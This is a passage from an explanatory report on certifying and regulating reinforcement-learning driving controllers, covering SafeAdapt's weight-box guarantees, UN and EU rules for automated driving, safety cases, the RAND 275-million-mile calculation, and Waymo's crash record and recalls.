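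| Training on the new grid | Safe choice in listed states, old grid | Safe runs, old grid | Goal reached, old grid | Goal reached, new grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unrestricted | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| With EWC penalty | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

After unrestricted training, the network still chose safely in 88% of the listed states, but only one run in ten was safe, because a single wrong choice on the route can end it in a hole. An average over states can therefore hide a serious loss of safety.

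SafeAdapt's safety on the old grid does not depend on its ten safe runs, because the proof covers every network in the box. On their own, those ten runs against the penalty's six would be fairly weak evidence that the box is better than the penalty, especially as the researchers list only one penalty strength.

In the other game, Poisoned Apple, the figure collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones. All the runs on the old task were safe, even after unrestricted training, but unrestricted training and EWC left unsafe choices in about 7% of the listed states. SafeAdapt left none and earned a reward of 0.96 on the new task, the same as unrestricted training and higher than EWC's 0.86. However, its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, so the box did not preserve the skill of collecting apples.

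Anisimov and colleagues also tried larger versions of Frozen Lake with a different layout. SafeAdapt kept every run on the old grid safe at all three sizes tested, 4 by 4, 6 by 6 and 8 by 8. The share of safe runs was 0.30, 0.10 and 0.12 with EWC, and zero at every size with unrestricted training. SafeAdapt's success rate on the new task was 1.00, 1.00 and 0.88, while the other two methods always succeeded. The 0.88 fits seven successes in eight runs, rather than a total of ten runs, so it is only weak evidence that the box of allowed weights becomes too restrictive as the task grows.

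### Gaps in the guarantee

The box protects behaviour only on the old task. If the new grid has a hole in a new place, the certificate does not guarantee that the figure will avoid it. The proof also assumes that the policy always takes its most probable action, but PPO explores by choosing actions at random according to their probabilities. In the lorry example, a certified network could give the unsafe lane change a probability of 20%, so a car exploring this way on its old roads could make that lane change even with every weight inside the box.

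The box may also contain no good policy for the new task. Suppose the old list forbids crossing a solid line, but roadworks now require it. If the network's inputs look the same in both situations, no network in the box will cross the line. In Frozen Lake, the network received the task number as an input, so it could learn different behaviour for each grid.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed the underlying method for tasks such as image classification. To protect several old tasks, they keep the weights inside all of the tasks' boxes at once. The space where the boxes overlap can only shrink as tasks are added, which makes the problem harder. They also found that the largest box is not always the most useful, because the search tended to widen the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output, while weights needed for the next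 task could barely move.

In deep networks, the early layers can end up almost frozen, because a small change there passes through every later layer and widens the final ranges most. That would be a serious drawback for a controller that works from camera images, because adapting to snow, for instance, might require changes in those layers.

### From a finite grid to a road

SafeAdapt needs a finite list of states, but driving states are continuous. Even the car-following network with four inputs would have 100 million states if each input were divided into 100 steps, and the network could still behave differently at values between the steps.

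One option is to check a random sample of the states the car will meet. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give a formula for the extra margin this requires:

margin = √(ln(1 / β) / (2N))

N is the number of sampled states and β is the accepted chance of error. With 10,000 states and a β of 5%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. Even if the network were safe in every sampled state, under the formula it could still make unsafe choices in up to 1.2% of states. At ten decisions a second, that could be one unsafe choice about every eight seconds.

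Another option is to check a grid of points and require a safety margin at each. If a safety value changes by at most 2 per metre and every state is within 0.1 metres of a checked point, a margin of 0.2 at the points ensures safety at every state between them. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this principle in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* to handle a new fixed obstacle that appears after release. They change the policy and its proof only in a region around the obstacle, which preserves the old behaviour everywhere else.

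The method handled five new obstacles in each of four small simulated systems, including a pendulum and a car on a hill. The average reward fell by 16.2%. Most later repairs took 10 to 90 seconds, but the first one for the pendulum took more than 15 minutes. Such delays might be acceptable for roadworks that stay for months, but not for a car that pulls out.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoid the gaps between points with a controller that divides the continuous states into finitely many cells and takes one fixed action in each. Their software computes reachable sets for the car under this controller. If a set touches the unsafe region, the software changes the actions in selected cells, going back to earlier moments if necessary, and checks again.

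They repaired five simulated cruise controllers, each in about 19 seconds, and proved that none would ever hit a car ahead travelling at constant speed. Ordinary further training with a safety objective did not make any controller it was tried on completely safe, even in tests. So far, the repair method works only for systems with few state variables. It also repairs a finished controller instead of certifying a region in which learning can continue. If a car kept learning in the other cells, it could reach new states, and the software would have to repeat the proof.

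SafeAdapt labels an action unsafe only if it could cause harm at the next step, so it has the same weakness as a constraint layer that checks only one step ahead. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield instead. The highway shield already provides such labels, though only for its simplified traffic model.

Continuous steering and braking would need a different test from M / (1 + M), because they have no short list of actions to count. The software could instead compute the range of accelerations that any network in the box might output in a given state, and check that the whole range is safe. Computing this range more tightly would allow bigger boxes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a tool for checking neural controllers over continuous states. Anisimov and colleagues name the same tool as a more precise but slower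 substitute for their own bounds.

Even with these changes, the box would constrain only which actions the network chooses, not what those actions do to the car. If the brakes wear, engineers would have to redo the list. If the current weights then failed the new check, there would be no safe box around them.

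## What approval rules and driving records can establish

Proofs, shields and limits on a network's weights can all provide evidence that a controller is safe. Who decides whether that evidence is sufficient depends on where the vehicle is sold. In the European Union, an authority tests and approves each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, and the country has no federal safety rule written for automated driving.

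### A UN regulation that is not yet in force

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The two texts share a technical basis but differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement and binds the parties that apply it, which usually include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. It is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so gives the forum written notice of the reason, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global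 Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator.

The binding text must still pass a six-month period in which member countries can object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, a stated set of conditions such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Within that domain, the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer has to run a safety management system, submit a safety case, monitor its cars in service and report serious events. According to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told the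 forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests.

Sidley notes that the draft global text sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no specific technology. A manufacturer can therefore use a network that nobody can interpret, without proving anything about it mathematically. Test results would count as evidence, as would a proof or a readable decision tree.

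The comparison with a careful driver is also open to interpretation. Guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows a manufacturer to compare its system with data on real drivers, a description of good behaviour, or both, and treats no approach as better than another. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objects that a hypothetical driver is an insufficient standard without objective criteria. It also warns that a safety case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation" if nobody independent examines it. This risk is greater in the United States than under Regulation 185, which requires an approval authority to review the case.

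### European law and the voluntary standards

The EU already has its own binding regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval rules soon after it is adopted.

The EU's AI Act (2024) affects these vehicles only indirectly. Its main duties for high-risk AI do not apply to vehicles that need type approval, but the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules. One duty is to make a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, which an explanation added afterwards might satisfy. Under another provision, systems that keep learning after release need no new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance and the first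 assessment covered them. A car that could adjust a single gain between two tested limits would fit these conditions much better than one that could change every weight in a network.

Three voluntary standards add detail. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no part has failed, such as when the racing car's laser scanner received no return from a shiny wall. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists an annex to it on machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in series-production road vehicles. BSI's *Road vehicles* gives its scope, which includes unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs of an AI model, systematic errors and hardware faults. UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain and how an assessor should examine it.

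| Text | Binding? | Requires an interpretable network or a proof? | Changes after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Where countries apply it, from early 2027 at the earliest | No | Changes that affect the approval go back to the authority |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | No | Changes to the approved system go back to the authority |
| EU AI Act | Only indirectly for type-approved vehicles | Users must be able to interpret outputs; no proof | Learning may continue within changes assessed in advance |
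| ISO 21448 | No | No | Manufacturer monitors the cars and reassesses new risks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | No | Manufacturer monitors the AI and re-evaluates it after changes |
| UL 4600 | No | No | Manufacturer updates the safety case |

A voluntary standard can still matter in practice, since a manufacturer can use compliance with it as evidence in a safety case.

### How the rules treat an update

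Vehicle regulators treat changed software as a new version, which is an obstacle to online learning, though none of these texts bans it outright. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records a carmakers' representative supporting the view of the UN working party on automated vehicles that a new version of AI software needs approval if the software is relevant to type approval. The forum's 2024 guidance is slightly looser. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), updates must not "significantly modify" certified functions unless certification resumes.

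The word "significantly" is difficult to apply to a neural network because the size of a change in the weights may not match the size of its effect on the driving. Even a small change can alter an action in a rare situation. The manufacturer has to test the new behaviour before anyone can judge how significant the change is.

A more recent document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes regulated safety systems as ones that do not train in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must verify, validate and assess again before distributing it under UN Regulation 156, the rules for software updates. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a revised series of those rules requires a software identification number for updates after a car's registration. An investigator can use this number to find out which version was controlling a car when it crashed.

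If each change needed a new assessment, a car that learned as often as Puccetti's BMW would require thousands of assessments per hour of driving. The rules easily accommodate a policy that is trained offline and frozen before release, but they are hard to apply to one that keeps learning in each car. Regulators have discussed in-car learning for years. An earlier UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs lists continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to a whole fleet, as an issue still to be addressed.

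The rules may change. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group behind Regulation 185 has asked for a mandate to amend it, with final drafts due by January 2029. It also reports that a UN draft on AI in vehicles lists black-box behaviour, insufficient test coverage and differences between training data and real conditions among the risks.

### A safety case for a frozen policy

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) lists evidence about the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the manufacturer's safety management. The case must also show why this evidence, taken together, supports the claims.

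Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a frozen policy that drives on motorways behind a constraint layer. The main claim is that the car is at least as safe there as a competent and careful driver. An invented and much simplified case could support it with five others:

1. The layer blocks every action that could cause a collision according to its model. The evidence is a proof and a check that the code matches it.
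2. The model fits the real car. The evidence is a set of measured braking distances and perception errors, all within the limits that the proof assumes.
3. If the layer finds no permitted action, a fallback manoeuvre keeps the remaining risk low. The evidence comes from track tests and simulated cut-ins.
4. The policy drives well and rarely needs the layer. The evidence is its record in simulation and on test roads, including the rate of corrections.
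5. Every car runs the software that the manufacturer tested. The evidence is a digital signature on the weights and a record of every update.

The claims depend on each other. The proof establishes little if worn brakes make the second claim false. The third and fourth claims are necessary because another driver can cut in so closely that the layer has no safe action left.

If the car starts to learn online, the fifth claim becomes false at the first update, and the fourth is no longer supported, because the tests were run on the earlier weights. The first claim still holds, because its proof applies to any network.

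An update can weaken the third claim in a less obvious way. Suppose the layer finds no permitted action in one of every 100,000 corrections. With a policy that needs 25 corrections an hour, this happens once in 4,000 hours. If an update raises the rate to 250 an hour, and the new corrections are no easier than the old ones, the layer finds no permitted action once in 400 hours. The layer and the fallback have not changed, but the car relies on the fallback ten times as often.

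The manufacturer could try to repair the case by replacing the fifth claim with a weaker one, that the weights stay inside a certified box like SafeAdapt's. The fourth claim would then have to hold for every network in the box. SafeAdapt's proof covers the choice of safe actions in a list of states, which is only part of driving well.

### A certification proposal from aviation

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have proposed rules specifically for reinforcement learning in aviation tasks such as air traffic control, aircraft taxiing and runway scheduling (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024, *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*). The rules are a starting point for discussion, and no authority has to follow them.

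The proposal sorts applications into four levels according to how much authority the software has and how bad the worst foreseeable outcome would be. At Level D, a human operator can compensate for an error. At Level C, an error could cause discomfort, make operations less efficient or injure a few people. At Level B an error could kill people, and at Level A it could kill many. An automated car would presumably belong at Level B or A.

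Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish policies stored as tables from those that use approximations such as neural networks. An engineer can check a table to see which action follows from each state. The researchers consider this impossible for a deep network, so at the two highest levels they would limit its use to combinations of states and actions that the applicant has already tested.

That limit is too strict for ordinary driving, because traffic never repeats exactly. The proposal would be more practical for cars if it allowed proofs about ranges of states.

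The treatment of updates is easier to transfer:

| Level | What an update requires |
|---|---|
| D | The applicant declares that existing functions will not suffer |
| C | Extensive robustness tests across the expected range of operation |
| B | New certification after retraining; separate certification of an extension only if existing functions demonstrably stay the same |
| A | New certification after any change |

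The exception at Level B resembles what SafeAdapt is designed to achieve, but SafeAdapt would probably not qualify for it. In the game with poisoned apples, its network stayed safe on the old task, but its reward on that task fell by more than half, so an applicant could not claim that the existing functions had stayed the same.

Ribeiro and colleagues also want applicants to submit the weights, the training software and, for some methods, the stored experience. An assessor could then confirm which policy the evidence describes and repeat the tests, even if they couldn't interpret the network.

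### The case for judging a car by its results

There is a strong argument for focusing less on the network and more on what happens on the road. Nobody can read a human driver's brain or prove that a person will always brake in time, yet authorities license people after watching them drive. If an automated car injures far fewer people than human drivers do, keeping it off the road until researchers can explain its network would cause avoidable injuries.

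Driving results can also reflect causes of failure that a proof leaves out. The verified racing-car networks crashed because their lasers failed in a way that the model excluded. A crash record would have counted those crashes even if nobody had anticipated the cause. A readable controller can also drive badly, since a person can understand every step of a dangerous rule.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, accept part of this argument. They consider it impractical to prove a car safe in every possible situation, and note that nobody has yet done so for real traffic. They propose that developers instead prove that the overall probability of failure is below a set limit, so a car could fail in some rare scenarios and still be acceptable. Developers would calculate the overall probability by adding up the probabilities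 of all the scenarios in which the car fails.

He and colleagues do not think counting failures in a simulator is enough, because differences between the simulator and the road can hide risks. Counting failures on real roads avoids that problem but takes a great deal of driving.

### Where 275 million miles comes from

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If an automated car had exactly this rate, r, the probability of driving n miles without a death would be approximately:

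e^(−rn)

To show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse, the distance must be long enough that a car with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years, assuming no deaths. With one death, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars' death rate is no more than half the human rate would take 550 million miles without a death.

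Manufacturers can't drive anywhere near these distances before release, so a fatality record can't be the basis for the first approval. A large fleet can reach them afterwards. Injury crashes are more frequent than deaths and provide evidence much sooner, so Waymo's record of injury crashes is more informative than its record of deaths.

### Waymo's record and its recalls

Waymo, the US robotaxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

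Chance cannot explain a difference of this size. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180. Random variation would typically change Waymo's count by up to about 26 in either direction, which would still mean 79% to 85% fewer crashes. The choice of comparison matters more than chance, because the human crash rate has to come from similar roads.

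Waymo's record is much less conclusive about deaths. Its cars have driven close to 275 million miles, but that would pass Kalra and Paddock's test only if there had been no fatal crash and if 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles were the right rate for the places where Waymo operates. That rate is an average for all US roads, including fast rural ones.

A fleet with a good average safety record can also have a dangerous fault. In November 2026, the Carscoops article *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* reported that one of the two still had no fix. Earlier that month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reports. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no vehicles collided, so these events would not appear in a count of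 injury crashes.

Even a fault that injures people may barely change the total. If it caused one injury crash every 50 million miles, it would add about five to the 180 in the example. Regulators and engineers therefore need reports of individual events as well as rates. Conversely, Consumer Reports also points out that a number of crashes means little without the number of miles driven.

Waymo's record is little evidence about reinforcement learning by itself, because the 82% reflects the combined effect of the sensors, the learned models, the separate safety checks, the operating rules and the choice of roads. Waymo says reinforcement learning is one part of the driver's training, and its researchers showed in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) that adding it to imitation learning reduced failures in the hardest simulated scenarios by over 38%. None of this shows how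 much of the released driver's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

A driving record is evidence only about the software that produced it and the roads where it was collected. A good record on city streets, for example, does not show how a car will react to a closed freeway lane, as Waymo's freeway problems illustrate.

The first part matters because fleets receive frequent updates. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. The fleet then drives 24 million miles on each version, less than a tenth of the 275 million. Even a version four times as deadly as the average US driver would have a 35% chance of going those six weeks without a death.

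Injury crashes are even more useful. At the rates in the earlier example, human drivers would have about 89 over 24 million miles and the automated cars about 16. Even if chance had lowered the automated cars' number and the true average were 26, they would still have 71% fewer than human drivers. A company can show that each version causes fewer injuries than human drivers, but only after that version has been on the road for a while.

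Manufacturers can reply that a new version usually builds on the old one. Engineers can run both versions through the same simulated scenarios and concentrate on those where the two behave differently. If the new version handles a junction exactly as the old one did, the miles the old version drove there remain relevant. Sidley explains that under the draft global regulation, manufacturers can use evidence from simulation, track and road, but are expected to show that their simulations are credible.

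The comparison has to let each version drive, because planning well on recorded frames did not guarantee driving well in Gao and colleagues' tests. The scenarios must also include the rare events in which an update does harm.

Staged release catches some of what simulation misses. The company installs the new version in a few cars, perhaps with safety drivers, and adds more if the results are good. In the example, the old version has an injury crash every 1.5 million miles. If the new version crashes twice as often, it still has a 26% chance of completing its first million miles without an injury crash. Ruling out a doubling at 95% confidence takes about 2.25 million miles without one. Hard braking and corrections by a safety layer happen more often, so they can give an earlier warning.

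This reply is convincing for a sequence of frozen versions, especially if each differs only slightly from the last. It is much less convincing for cars that learn separately, because each car would have its own policy, which might last only until the next update. The company would have no time to test each policy in simulation or in a few cars first.
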